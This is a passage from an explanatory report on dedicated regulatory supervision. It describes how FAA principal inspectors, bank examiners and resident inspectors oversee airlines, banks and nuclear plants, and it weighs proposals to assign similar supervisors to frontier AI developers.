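# Principal inspectors at airlines and proposals for resident regulators at frontier AI developers

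## What it means to assign a regulator to one firm

Most companies that answer to a safety or financial regulator are inspected from time to time, but a few have officials assigned solely to them. In the United States, these are chiefly the biggest banks, the nuclear power plants and the large airlines. Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for the few firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

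The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a part of the US Treasury that supervises more than 1,300 institutions, uses both kinds of oversight. Its community-bank examiners reach each bank about every 12 to 18 months, review a sample of its loans and controls, write a report and move on to the next. Examiners on its large-bank teams return to the same bank week after week. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the large-bank staff at about 720 examiners for 20 banks in March 2018. That is an average of 36 per bank, though some are specialists who work across several banks. Those 20 banks held about 86 percent of national banking assets.

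The visiting examiner relies on the last report and a sense of how similar banks look. The examiner on the large-bank team may know that the bank replaced a senior risk officer in March and that one trading desk has been close to its limits ever since. That examiner also has to meet with the same managers again the following week.

### What supervision is

The principal inspector and the proposed resident regulator are both supervisory roles. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* takes the idea of supervision from bank regulation and describes it as the power to demand information combined with discretion in acting on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data without opening a formal investigation. They can then choose how to respond, from informal advice to required changes, a delayed product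 launch or penalties.

Access to a firm's internal information and authority to order changes are each of little use without the other. An official who can read every memo but order nothing can only observe, while one who can order changes but sees only what the firm publishes will probably order the wrong ones. An official with the right to ask for anything also needs discretion over what to request. At a large bank, an OCC team that finds a weakness can raise it in conversation with managers or issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", a written notice to the board and senior management. The OCC can also take formal enforcement action, which it makes public. The choice depends largely on how serious the examiners judge the weakness to be.

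Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, firms that cannot tell in advance what will satisfy the supervisor, and officials who use their powers too zealously. In the longer paper behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can reach the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

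Supervision is easily confused with product certification, audits and model evaluations, but a supervisor examines the firm itself. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, it approves an aircraft's design, not how an airline trains the mechanics who maintain it. An audit compares a firm's records or procedures with a standard that both sides know beforehand, and it ends in an opinion. The firm often chooses and pays the auditor, who has no power to order anything. A model evaluation, the usual safety test in AI, measures what one model does under test conditions, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The result applies only to that version of the model with those tools attached. A supervisor may draw on all three kinds of check. If an evaluation is reassuring, the supervisor can still ask who chose the test, how long the testers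 had, and what the company would have done with a bad result.

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An early definition of "frontier" models, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), covers highly capable foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many uses) whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Wills names four such developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and even a generous count of the American companies reaches only about half a dozen. With so few firms, a government could afford a separate team for each. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law itself should apply to the large developer, not to particular models or their uses.

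Many of the decisions an overseer would care about come before a model's release, so a check at release may come too late or cover the wrong thing. The developer decides how far to train the model, which dangers to test for, what counts as a pass, and whether its own engineers may use the model before any customer has seen it. Wills lists among the main advantages of supervision that officials would hear of new capabilities the company has found but not announced, and would see how the company uses its own AI tools. Early oversight matters because, according to *Frontier AI Regulation*, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and once a model is out it is hard to prevent misuse or stop the capability from spreading.

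Supervisors seldom try to measure every risk in a firm themselves. They look first at how the firm measures its own risks. In aviation, the legal name for a firm's formal process for finding, assessing and controlling safety risks is a safety management system (SMS), which the regulator accepts and then checks. The federal rule, published in *Safety Management Systems* on eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires an SMS to include a safety policy, a procedure for managing risks, a way of checking that the controls work, and safety training and communication. An airline must also give the FAA, on request, the data that prove it has an SMS.

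An overseer who works this way checks how the firm inspects itself. This saves a great deal of labour, but the overseer may also miss hazards that the firm's own process misses, unless somebody looks for them directly.

### Dedicated, continuous and resident

People who talk about "putting a regulator inside" a company usually conflate three features of supervision: that it is dedicated, continuous and resident. Supervision is dedicated when the agency assigns staff to one firm, wherever those staff sit. It is continuous when the agency relies on a steady flow of information and contact as well as periodic inspections. It is resident when a public official, such as an examiner or inspector, has a permanent post at the supervised bank or nuclear plant. Supervision by a resident inspector at a nuclear plant typically has all three features, which may be why people associate the whole arrangement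 with residents.

The OCC's large-bank teams show that a regulator can be dedicated to one firm without being resident there. The agency assigns each team to a specific bank, but GAO found some teams working in the OCC's own offices and others on the bank's premises, with the same job and powers. Dedicated teams that watch their firm only intermittently are rarer, because a team with one firm has little else to do between examinations. Its attention becomes more or less continuous whether or not anyone planned it.

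Supervision can be continuous without any assigned staff. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, collects reports of trades from across the US securities markets and runs software over them to find signs of manipulation. The reports arrive all the time, and the system needs no official assigned to a particular broker or based at its offices. This kind of continuous supervision is limited, however, because it relies on trades being reported in a standard form, and the software will not detect that a trading manager has become evasive.

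Ordinary bank examinations involve physical presence without lasting assignment to one firm. Federal law requires the OCC to examine banks on site, so examiners may spend days or weeks at a community bank. Then they leave, and no examiner is assigned to that bank until the next examination. Strictly speaking, a resident stays, but it would be odd to pay for a permanent desk for an official with no lasting responsibility for the firm, so these temporary visits are about as close as one gets to residence without assignment.

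Separating the three lets an agency ask which one produces the benefit. If the benefit comes from knowing one firm well, the agency can get it with dedicated staff in a government office who have good access to the firm's records. The agency needs a desk at the firm if the benefit comes from what its staff overhear there. Wills also warns that supervisors with access to a company's secrets become a target for hackers. One way to limit that danger is for officials to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take no copies away. That is a reason for visits, or perhaps a desk, but it has little to do with how closely officials supervise the firm.

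### Information asymmetry and capture

The case for assigning staff to one firm begins with information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows more about its own risks than its overseer does. Part of the problem is missing data. The other part, which GAO includes in its definition, is that a regulator who depends on the firm for specialised knowledge may be unable to treat what the firm provides with any scepticism. More reports help with missing data but do little for an official who cannot tell a good report from a bad one.

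A current example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI allows that uncertainty about what the duty covers may explain some of this, so OpenAI may not have been trying to hide anything. Either way, the AI Office learns through this channel only what the company judges to be reportable.

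An official who follows one company closely can get around this problem. Someone who has read a firm's risk reports for two years knows what a normal one looks like, notices when a familiar section disappears, and knows which engineer to ask. Repeated dealings also change the firm's incentives. As Wills points out, a company that is open with its supervisors can expect lighter oversight, while one that hides something has to deal with the same people afterwards.

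An assigned team still knows less than the firm it supervises. The banks and thrifts under the OCC employed 1.3 million people at the end of 2017, and a team of a few dozen examiners assigned to one bank mostly reads material the bank has prepared for itself or for them. The claim for dedicated supervision is that an assigned team will know more than a visiting one.

The drawback is that gaining this knowledge brings regulators close to the firm. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, observes that the two staffs must interact often because firms hold more information than their regulators, and that it is hard to say objectively whether such ties are essential or corrupting. The corrupting extreme is regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the firm's interests over the public's.

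Regulatory capture can be material or cultural. Material capture works through self-interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists bribes, agencies' dependence on regulated firms for funding, pressure on agencies from legislators the industry supports, and officials' hopes of better-paid jobs later. Cultural capture doesn't require these incentives. Officials come to see the world as the firm's staff do, which Kwak attributes to a sense of belonging to the same group, deference to people of higher status, and social ties. A culturally captured examiner can be honest, hard-working and convinced that a lenient decision is right.

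Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by a team preparing the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for. Kwak explains that a large bank's main regulator usually keeps a group of employees at the bank, and that these employees had come to identify with the bank and see the officials from Washington as outsiders.

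One remark at one meeting is weak evidence, and it may have been a joke. The experiments Kwak cites are stronger. In one, random assignment to a platoon was enough to make officer trainees in the Swiss army trust fellow members more than they trusted others, and act in a more trustworthy way towards them. The effect on examiners could well be weaker, because an examiner and a banker have opposed roles, while members of a platoon are on the same side.

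Assigning staff to one firm increases the risk of both forms of capture. The firm learns which officials make decisions about it, and those officials learn which potential employer has had the best chance to see their work. Daily contact also builds familiarity and makes officials reluctant to spoil a working relationship. GAO mentions studies in which regulators come to value such relationships and avoid decisions that could harm them. The risk grows with the pay gap between the regulator and the firm, which Wills expects to be wide in AI.

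Whether capture defeats the case for dedicated supervision depends on how severe it is. Kwak distinguishes strong capture, where regulation harms the public, from weak capture, where it does less good than it should. A weakly captured team may still be better than no team, or than an unfamiliar inspector who visits once a year. The two kinds of capture are hard to tell apart in practice. A decision that pleases the firm may be correct, and Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

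Agencies therefore tend to act on the risk without waiting for proof, and the simplest step is to limit how long an official stays with one firm. The OCC requires the examiner in charge of each large bank to move to a different bank every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and also supervises banks, had no such rule for its case managers when GAO reviewed it in 2024, and American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that a case manager could stay with the same large bank for years. A fixed term limits how attached an official can become to a bank, but it also replaces that official every few years with someone who knows the bank less well.

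## How the FAA assigns inspectors to an airline and what they do

The FAA assigns three principal inspectors to an airline, one each for flight operations, maintenance and avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems). They work for the Flight Standards Service, the part of the FAA that certifies and oversees pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair shops. At a large bank, one examiner in charge leads the oversight team, which is why fixed terms matter there.

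### Offices, units and teams

The FAA's *Flight Standards Service Organizational Handbook* (2026), in force since 11 February, divides the service into four offices. The Office of Air Carrier Safety Assurance oversees the airlines, and the Office of General Aviation Safety Assurance oversees private flying and most other certificate holders. The Office of Safety Standards writes standards and guidance, and the Office of Foundational Business trains inspectors, registers aircraft and audits the service itself. An inspector who has spent years with one airline therefore applies rules that colleagues in another office wrote, and if friendly to the airline can interpret those rules generously but would find it hard to rewrite them.

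The FAA's airline office has six divisions, and its field offices are called certificate management offices (CMOs). Each CMO oversees one large airline or a group of airlines. The certificate is the FAA's permission to operate as an airline, and certificate management means overseeing an airline after it receives one. A CMO that oversees several airlines may set up a certificate management unit for each. The people responsible for an airline form its certificate management team (CMT).

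The FAA handbook lists seven kinds of work for these teams. They help a carrier obtain its certificates, inspect and audit it, look for risks in its data, enforce FAA policy, advise on technical and regulatory questions, take part in accident investigations, and arrange training for their own members and the airline's staff. The team that explains to an airline how to comply with a rule also decides later whether it has complied. This saves both sides time, but inspectors may be slow to find fault with procedures they helped shape.

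The FAA's *Office of Air Carrier Safety Assurance* (2026), a draft organisation chart from August, shows 20 certificate management offices. Nine are named after airlines: American, Southwest, SkyWest, Delta, United, Alaska, JetBlue, FedEx and UPS. Most of the others have regional names such as Midwest or South Florida. An office's name is only a rough guide to its workload. In the FAA's older *ACSA Division Oversight* list, the New York office oversaw JetBlue and Breeze Airways, while the Chicago office oversaw only Air Wisconsin.

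The FAA's United Airlines office, whose work federal auditors examined in 2026, oversees one airline certificate and the airline's own repair station from four cities. According to the FAA's *United Airlines CMO*, the three supervisory principal inspectors are based near Chicago. The Denver staff oversee flight operations and crew training worldwide, and the Houston and San Francisco staff oversee maintenance. The FAA's *Delta Airlines CMO* lists similar responsibilities for the Delta office, which covers the airline, its repair stations in Atlanta and Minneapolis, and its aircrew training centre.

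The Orlando office oversees five smaller carriers: Western Global, National, Piedmont, CommuteAir and Sterling. Its inspectors work from locations across the United States, according to the FAA's *Orlando CMO*. For the Dallas/Fort Worth office, the FAA's *Dallas/Fort Worth CMO* lists five airlines, schools for aircraft dispatchers, and operators that fly large aircraft outside ordinary airline service, including ConocoPhillips and Dow Chemical.

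A carrier in a shared office still has its own team. In May 2025 the FAA's *Pacific Certificate Management Office*, a staff directory, listed separate teams for Allegiant Air, Empire Air, Kaiser Air and Mountain Air Cargo. Allegiant's team had three frontline managers, based in Little Rock, Spokane and a suburb of Chicago, and the other teams had one each. The manager of the whole office worked from Houston, in the United office's rooms. The smaller carriers share mostly management. The manager of a shared office can compare several carriers and may be able to move people to one that is in trouble, but has less time for each than the manager of the Delta office has for Delta.

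### The principal inspectors and the people who work for them

Each principal inspector is responsible for making sure that the airline meets federal aviation regulations in one field. The principal operations inspector oversees how the airline flies, including its crews, their training and the procedures in their manuals. The principal maintenance inspector oversees how the airline and its contractors inspect and repair aircraft, and the principal avionics inspector does the same for electronic equipment such as radios and navigation systems. Because maintenance and avionics overlap, the FAA tells those two principals to work together when they assess a carrier. A new navigation system could easily involve all three, because crews need procedures for it, technicians have to install it, and the maintenance schedule has to include it.

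At the largest airlines the principals are also managers. The FAA's *Position Classification Guide* (1998) describes the jobs around them, and though it is old, the titles at United and Delta still match it. An assistant principal inspector shares all the principal's duties. An airline with 100 or more large turbine-powered aircraft can have partial program managers, each responsible for one fleet, such as its Boeing 737s. On the operations side, an aircrew program manager oversees the training and testing of crews on one type of aircraft and supervises the examiners who test pilots on the FAA's behalf. Journeyman inspectors carry out individual inspections and report to more senior colleagues. They can judge what they have inspected but have no continuing responsibility for the airline.

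Geographic inspectors work from a local FAA office and oversee aviation within its territory, whichever company is flying there. They can check an airline's aircraft at airports that the FAA team assigned to that airline seldom visits, but they know the airline less well. A geographic inspector might see that a mechanic skipped a step without knowing that the airline rewrote the procedure last month or that the same thing happened at two other airports.

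All of these inspectors are federal employees, and the FAA pays them from money that Congress appropriates. The airline does not contribute to their salaries. This rules out one of the routes to material capture that Kwak describes, though the hope of a better-paid job at the airline could still influence inspectors.

The inspectors also have their desks in government offices. The Delta team is based at an FAA office in Hapeville, Georgia, near Atlanta's airport. In the terms used earlier, the arrangement is dedicated and continuous but not resident. Inspectors spend a good deal of time in hangars, training centres and cockpits, but they go there for a particular job and then leave. Unlike a nuclear plant, an airline has no single site where a resident could watch most of what matters. The United office therefore puts staff in several of the cities where United does its work. United trains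 its pilots in Denver, for instance, and overhauls aircraft in San Francisco.

Workload determines much of the staffing. Under the FAA's 1998 guide, an office could appoint a supervisory principal inspector when the work in one field needed at least three inspectors besides the supervisor. If that threshold still applies, the three supervisory principals at Delta have at least nine inspectors between them. Managers set the pay grade of a principal without supervisory duties by adding up points for the complexity of the airline's certificate. This rewards harder work, but it also means an inspector could gain a higher grade because the assigned airline grew. The FAA's public descriptions of the United, Delta and Orlando offices name their managers but don't give the number of inspectors, so they can't be used for a comparison like GAO's of examiners per bank.

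### What a principal inspector can approve, refuse and demand

Principal inspectors have everyday power over an airline because it constantly needs permission. The clearest example is the airline's operations specifications, a document that accompanies its certificate and sets out which types of aircraft it may fly, which areas it may serve, how poor the visibility may be when its pilots land, and how it maintains its fleet. An airline that wants to fly a new type of aircraft or cross an ocean for the first time applies for an amendment, which the principal inspector in the relevant field reviews. The FAA can also impose an amendment the airline does not want, but except in an emergency, it must first give the airline written notice and a chance to respond.

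An airline can petition for reconsideration of a principal inspector's decision. The FAA handbook gives final authority to the Executive Director of the Flight Standards Service, who may delegate it. The right to petition protects airlines against arbitrary inspectors, one of the dangers that Wills concedes in any system of supervision. It also lets a large airline appeal to an inspector's superiors against a decision that is correct but inconvenient.

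Other documents need either approval or acceptance. Approval is a formal act that the regulations require before the airline can rely on the document. Acceptance is looser, and the inspector may only review the document and raise no objection. Part 121, the set of federal rules for scheduled airlines and large cargo carriers, requires airlines to prepare a manual for their flight, ground and management staff, keep it current and provide copies, according to the text reproduced in OMB.report's *Part 121 Operating Requirements*. Much of the manual needs only acceptance, but some parts, such as the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs, need approval.

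The FAA approves an airline's training programme in two stages. It first grants initial approval, which lets the airline begin teaching. Inspectors then watch the training, and the FAA grants final approval if the programme produces competent crews. This second stage is useful because a syllabus can look excellent on paper and still fail to teach pilots the skills it describes. The FAA can also require changes after final approval.

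An airline maintains its aircraft under a continuous airworthiness maintenance programme, which the FAA authorises through the operations specifications. The airline must also monitor whether the programme works, through a continuing analysis and surveillance system. The principal maintenance inspector checks both. *Air Carrier's Outsource Maintenance Provider Oversight Responsibilities* (2006), an FAA bulletin to principal inspectors, states that a mechanic at an outside repair shop who works on an airline's aircraft is acting for the airline and under its certificate, so the airline is responsible for the work as if its own employee had done it.

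Most of this work depends on a right of access. Under section 119.59 of the regulations, an airline must make its records available to the FAA and let the agency inspect it, and a refusal is grounds for suspending its certificate or operations specifications. The FAA bulletin told principal inspectors to use this section to get each airline's list of maintenance contractors. An FAA inspector who shows the proper credentials also has a legal right to ride in the cockpit and watch the crew work. An airline cannot deny this access because it has poor relations with its inspectors, although good relations probably help inspectors learn which records to ask for.

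A principal inspector who is not satisfied can withhold an approval, ask for more evidence, or plan further inspections before deciding. If an approved programme stops working, the principal can require the airline to change it. Principals cannot impose fines themselves. An inspector who believes the airline deserves a penalty investigates and writes a report, and FAA lawyers then handle the case. In practice, the power to withhold approval may matter more than the threat of a fine, because airlines constantly revise their fleets, routes and manuals, and a delayed approval can leave a new aircraft idle.

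### Checking the airline's systems

Inspectors once spent most of their effort checking individual aircraft, crews and records for departures from the rules. The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in May 1996 exposed the weakness of that approach. A maintenance contractor had put oxygen generators on board as cargo without making them safe, and they fed a fire that brought the aircraft down in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people. Federal accident investigators faulted ValuJet for failing to oversee the contractor, and the FAA for failing to monitor how ValuJet managed its maintenance, including its contractors. Inspectors could have found every ValuJet aircraft in order without learning that the airline had no reliable way of controlling its repair shops.

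In 1998 the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System at the largest airlines. Inspectors using it assessed whether the airline had sound processes for areas such as training and maintenance, and whether those processes worked. The system spread slowly, and the 2006 maintenance bulletin still had separate instructions for airlines outside it. By July 2007, the FAA's *Air Transportation Oversight System Version 1.2* (2007) described it as the agency's way of overseeing all Part 121 airlines.

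Contractors remained a problem. The 2006 bulletin responded to a December 2005 report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA. The Inspector General's staff found that airlines had called in outside mechanics for emergency repairs and then let them do scheduled and even critical work. These mechanics typically got about three hours of training on logbooks and paperwork, and the airlines surveyed had not audited whether the mechanics filled in maintenance records correctly. The FAA gave principal inspectors 90 days to evaluate every airline's arrangements. Inspectors had to check that the airline's list of contractors was complete and set out the work each could do, and that the airline confirmed a contractor's competence before work began. This kind of weakness still existed nine years after ValuJet, and a systems approach will miss it if inspectors' questions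 don't cover the process involved.

The Safety Assurance System replaced the older system. The FAA rolled it out in 2016 to standardise oversight and base it on risk and data, according to the agency's *Safety Assurance System (SAS)*. It combines policy, procedures and software, and adds no requirements for airlines.

Meanwhile, a 2015 FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, required every Part 121 airline to develop a safety management system (SMS), a formal way of managing its own risks. *Safety Management System* (2026), a chapter of Order 8900.1, the FAA's guidance for inspectors, explains how an SMS should work. An airline must analyse risks when it introduces or revises a system, writes a new operating procedure, or discovers a hazard or an ineffective control. A manager then decides whether the risk is acceptable and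 answers for that decision. Afterwards the airline collects data from audits, investigations and employee reports to see whether its controls are working.

When the data show a problem, the airline must work out whether staff failed to follow a sound procedure or followed it and it still failed. It corrects staff in the first case, for example by retraining them, and must redesign the procedure in the second. An airline that retrains people every time will never fix a bad procedure, so inspectors have good reason to check which remedy it keeps choosing.

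Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for domestic, flag, and supplemental operations*, airlines whose safety management system (SMS) was acceptable to the FAA by 28 May 2024 had a year to revise it to meet an amended rule. The FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2025) did not require inspectors to evaluate the design of a revised SMS. They would judge it by how it performed during ordinary surveillance. For a new airline, inspectors evaluate both the design and the performance of the SMS before the FAA certifies the airline.

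This choice has some merit, because safety manuals are easy to write and an inspector learns more from watching an airline handle a real hazard than from reading how it would handle one. But a badly designed revision can stay in use until an inspector happens to look at the part that is wrong. Small charter operators have even more latitude at the start. They have until May 2027 to declare that they have a compliant SMS, and the FAA says that acknowledging the declaration does not mean it has approved or accepted the system.

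Two safeguards help keep inspectors from relying too heavily on what an airline reports about itself. First, an airline may not use its safety management system (SMS) as a substitute for obeying other rules. It cannot skip a mandatory inspection because it considers the risk acceptable, or use a risk analysis to delay a correction. Second, inspectors rate the maturity of the SMS, meaning how well the airline can manage known risks and find new ones. If an airline handles a hazard well, inspectors can spend time elsewhere. The FAA uses the rating only internally, to decide how inspectors spend their time, and does not intend it to determine whether an airline may expand.

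The rating depends on inspectors looking beyond what the airline presents to them. The FAA warns that some organisations set safety objectives too simple to measure anything, and that a goal such as zero accidents is of limited use for managing safety. An airline could meet that goal for ten years while its maintenance records got worse.

### One oversight cycle

The Safety Assurance System has five modules, which inspectors work through in a loop. They record what the airline does, plan their assessments, assign staff, collect data, and then analyse the results and act on them. The comprehensive assessment plan sets out what the team will examine and when.

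The principal inspectors start with the risks they already know about. The software stores each airline's risk indicators, the actions the team has taken in response, and earlier assessments. If an airline is adding aircraft quickly and using more contractors, a principal can schedule more work on maintenance. Assessments are either design assessments, which check whether a procedure as written meets the standard, or performance assessments, which check whether it works in practice.

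Inspectors collect the data with standard questionnaires called data collection tools. The questions cover whether a mechanic followed the rule, and also whether somebody has clear responsibility and authority for the process, whether it has controls that keep risk acceptable, whether the airline measures the results, and whether the process connects properly with others. Inspectors can also add random checks, cockpit rides and reports of things they notice outside the plan. A reviewer checks the quality of each record, and the principal can send it back if it has too little detail to use.

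Assessments are due at the end of each quarter, and the principal has up to 30 days after that to finish. The FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS) Phase 3 Assessment Determination Matrix* (2019), a one-year notice whose contents the agency planned to fold into Order 8900.1, shows how the principal turns findings into a rating. The principal estimates the worst outcome that could reasonably follow and how often the problem would recur if the airline did nothing. For a performance assessment, the two estimates produce these scores:

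| Worst reasonable outcome | Remote: 1 to 3 times a year | Occasional: 4 to 9 times a year | Frequent: more than 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant: death, severe injury or severe damage | 5, orange | 6, orange | 7, red |
| Moderate: moderate injuries or substantial damage | 4, yellow | 5, orange | 6, orange |
| Minor: minor injuries or light damage | 1, green | 2, yellow | 3, yellow |

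A problem expected exactly ten times a year fits none of the frequency columns. This probably matters little, because principals adjust the numbers to the size of the airline. Ten errors a year is a much higher rate for an airline with nine aircraft than for one with 900.

If a finding scores 5 or more, the principal cannot affirm that the airline's process performs as it should, and at 7 the airline must redesign the process. If it scores from 1 to 4, the principal affirms the performance on condition that the airline deals with the problem. Every finding, even a green one, requires some action. Design assessments are stricter. A score of 4 or more blocks acceptance or approval, and so does any score if the finding involves a breach of a regulation.

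The principal's judgement decides most of the score. The FAA also tells principals to consider the airline's ability to manage risk and its attitude to compliance. A principal who trusts the airline can in good faith give it a lower score than an inspector who doesn't know it would. The principal must justify the score in writing, and a manager checks the score, the justification and the action.

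### A maintenance finding from discovery to closure

The following case is invented, but the steps come from FAA procedures, and the Inspector General's staff found the same fault at real airlines in 2005.

An FAA inspector visits an airport where an airline uses a contractor for overnight repairs. The inspector compares recent maintenance records with the airline's list of the work each contractor may do, which allows this one only minor tasks. But one record shows its mechanics adjusting a flight control and signing off a required inspection item, a task so critical that a specially qualified person must check it. The inspector tells the airline at once, and the airline has a qualified person re-inspect the aircraft before it flies again. The inspector then marks the relevant question in the data collection tool "unfavorable", cites the regulation, and records the warning to the airline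 under actions taken.

The aircraft is now safe, but the principal maintenance inspector needs to know whether the record reflects one person's mistake or a wider problem at the airline. The principal looks through earlier assessments, finds a similar complaint from another airport two years ago, and decides to collect more data. Adding new questionnaires to the plan automatically extends the assessment by a quarter, so the principal has to decide whether the airline can safely carry on as it is in the meantime.

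Inspectors at other airports find more cases, enough that the principal expects about five a year. A badly adjusted flight control could cause a fatal crash, so the principal rates the safety impact significant. The likelihood is occasional, which makes the score 6. A principal who saw only a paperwork error, with no reason to doubt the repairs, could have rated the impact minor and given the same records a 2. The airline would have had to act either way, but the assessment would have gone into the file as "affirmed with mitigation", and the next principal might have looked elsewhere.

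The remedy depends on the root cause as well as the score, so the principal has to find the cause first. In this case the mechanics are not really to blame. The airline's maintenance controllers phone contractors at night, and their copy of the list is months out of date. The procedure also does not require them to check what a contractor may do before they assign the job. Retraining the mechanics would not fix either problem.

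The principal must also choose between compliance action and legal enforcement. Compliance action is the FAA's term for correcting a breach without legal penalties, through measures such as counselling, training or a better procedure. The *Flight Standards Service Compliance Policy* (2015) made it part of the service's policy. A later FAA notice, *N 8900.343*, describes the approach as clarifying discretion that the law had already given the agency. Inspectors decide each case by following a procedure in Order 8900.1. They generally use compliance action for honest mistakes and flawed procedures, and enforcement when a violation was intentional or reckless, or when the airline will not or cannot correct it.

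Here the airline has been open about the problem and wants to fix it, so the principal inspector chooses compliance action. If emails had shown that managers knew the contractor lacked authorisation and kept using it because it was cheap, the principal would have started an enforcement case. An airline that expects a fine for every admission will admit less, and inspectors depend heavily on what airlines tell them. But compliance action also suits an inspector who has become too close to the airline. That danger became notorious in the Southwest cases and led to a cooling-off rule for former inspectors.

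Both routes leave a record. The FAA's *How to Document Regulatory Compliance Actions and Enforcement Actions in SAS* (2021) required principals to log the action in a tracking tool, even when the airline had corrected the fault immediately. The airline also runs the problem through its own safety management system. Because its staff followed a procedure that did not work, the airline has to redesign the procedure. It links the contractor list to the controllers' software so that they can no longer assign a job to a contractor who isn't authorized to do it. One of the airline's managers accepts responsibility for any remaining risk.

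After the new software arrives, the FAA requires the principal to confirm that the correction works before closing the item. A few months later, inspectors check a sample of overnight repairs at several airports, including the one where the first inspector found the problem. If the records match the list, the principal closes the item. If a controller has found a way around the software, perhaps by entering a critical repair as a minor one, the item stays open and the principal has to reconsider both the remedy and the airline's good faith. If the principal had chosen enforcement, the item could have closed only after the investigative report was submitted and the airline had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

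## Resident examiners at large banks and resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Examiners at the largest American banks work through a cycle much like the FAA's, in which they plan the year, collect information, rate what they find and follow up on faults. Some have desks inside the bank. The banks pay for the supervision, and the public learns very little about what the examiners conclude.

A large banking group usually has two teams of examiners, because the law divides supervision between agencies. The OCC supervises the national bank, which takes deposits and makes loans. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the holding company, which owns the bank and often a brokerage and other businesses. At JPMorgan Chase, for instance, the OCC team oversees the bank and the Fed team oversees the parent.

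### Who the examiners are and where they work

Each member of an OCC team works under the examiner in charge and follows one kind of risk, such as bad loans, trading losses, a shortage of cash or computer failures. Teams averaged 36 members in 2018, but those at the biggest banks are probably much larger, because these banks are many times the size of the smallest ones the OCC classes as "large".

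A bank gives a resident team offices and access to internal systems. Examiners can then read a risk report the day managers get it and, if a number puzzles them, ask in person whoever produced it.

Examiners based at a bank's headquarters can observe less of the bank directly than one might expect, though, because it may lend in Ohio, trade in London and run its computers in Texas. They see most of this through reports and screens, which would work equally well in a government office. This may be why the OCC has accepted both arrangements.

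The Fed's teams come from its 12 regional Reserve Banks, while the Board of Governors in Washington sets policy. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight largest holding companies. Its latest instructions to supervisors give no newer figure and only require managers to devote relatively more resources to large, complex firms and relatively fewer to small ones. Even 20 people is a small team for a company with more than 200,000 employees, and several of the eight are that large.

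British supervisors oversee big banks mostly from their own offices. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England responsible for the safety of banks, assigns staff to each major bank. They read its internal reports and visit for meetings and reviews. If they want more detail, they can require a report from an outside expert at the bank's expense. The expert may examine a question more deeply than a resident would, but only if someone has already thought to ask it.

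### The supervisory year

The team first assesses the bank's main risks and plans its examinations for the next 12 months, including when each will take place and which specialists it will need to borrow. If the bank has been lending heavily to property developers, the plan might include an examination of how the bank values the buildings that secure the loans.

Resident examiners spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send on their business lines, risk limits and internal controls. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from board members to specialists, and often ask how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. They may learn that the manager relied on a single model, or that a colleague objected and lost the argument, details that a standard report would probably omit.

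When the team finds a concern in its reading, it can run a targeted examination, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes as covering a bank's known and potential risks. Examiners request documents, test a sample of transactions and interview staff. They present their criticisms to managers at an exit meeting and then put them in writing.

In a horizontal examination, supervisors study the same question at several banks at once. This makes up for a weakness of dedicated teams, whose examiners may come to think of one bank's forecasting method as normal because they see it every week. If six other banks use more cautious assumptions, the team learns something it could not have learned from its own bank, however good its access.

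The team's conclusions feed into the bank's CAMELS ratings, which cover its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to meet demands for cash) and sensitivity to market prices. Each component gets a score from 1, the best, to 5, and so does the bank as a whole. The Fed draws on examination results, outstanding warnings and what examiners have learned between examinations, so an evasive answer at a routine meeting in March can affect a score in December. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from expanding, for example by buying a competitor.

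When examiners at either agency find a specific weakness, they can issue a written notice called a matter requiring attention (MRA). The Fed also has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention. The bank replies with a plan and deadlines, and examiners track the work until they close the matter. An MRA carries no fine. It works largely because managers know that an unresolved one can lower the bank's rating or lead to enforcement.

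Formal enforcement can mean a fine or a binding order. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened accounts without customers' consent, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until June 2025. Few penalties could hurt a bank more, and the Fed did not need a court judgment to impose it.

### Secrecy and fees

The public usually hears about a bank's problems only at the enforcement stage. Ratings, examination reports, MRAs and much of the correspondence about them are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency even when the bank has them in its files, and the bank may not show them to shareholders, journalists or another company without permission.

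One reason for the secrecy is that news of a bad rating could make depositors lose confidence and start a run on the bank. Another is that managers may speak more freely to an examiner who cannot repeat what they say.

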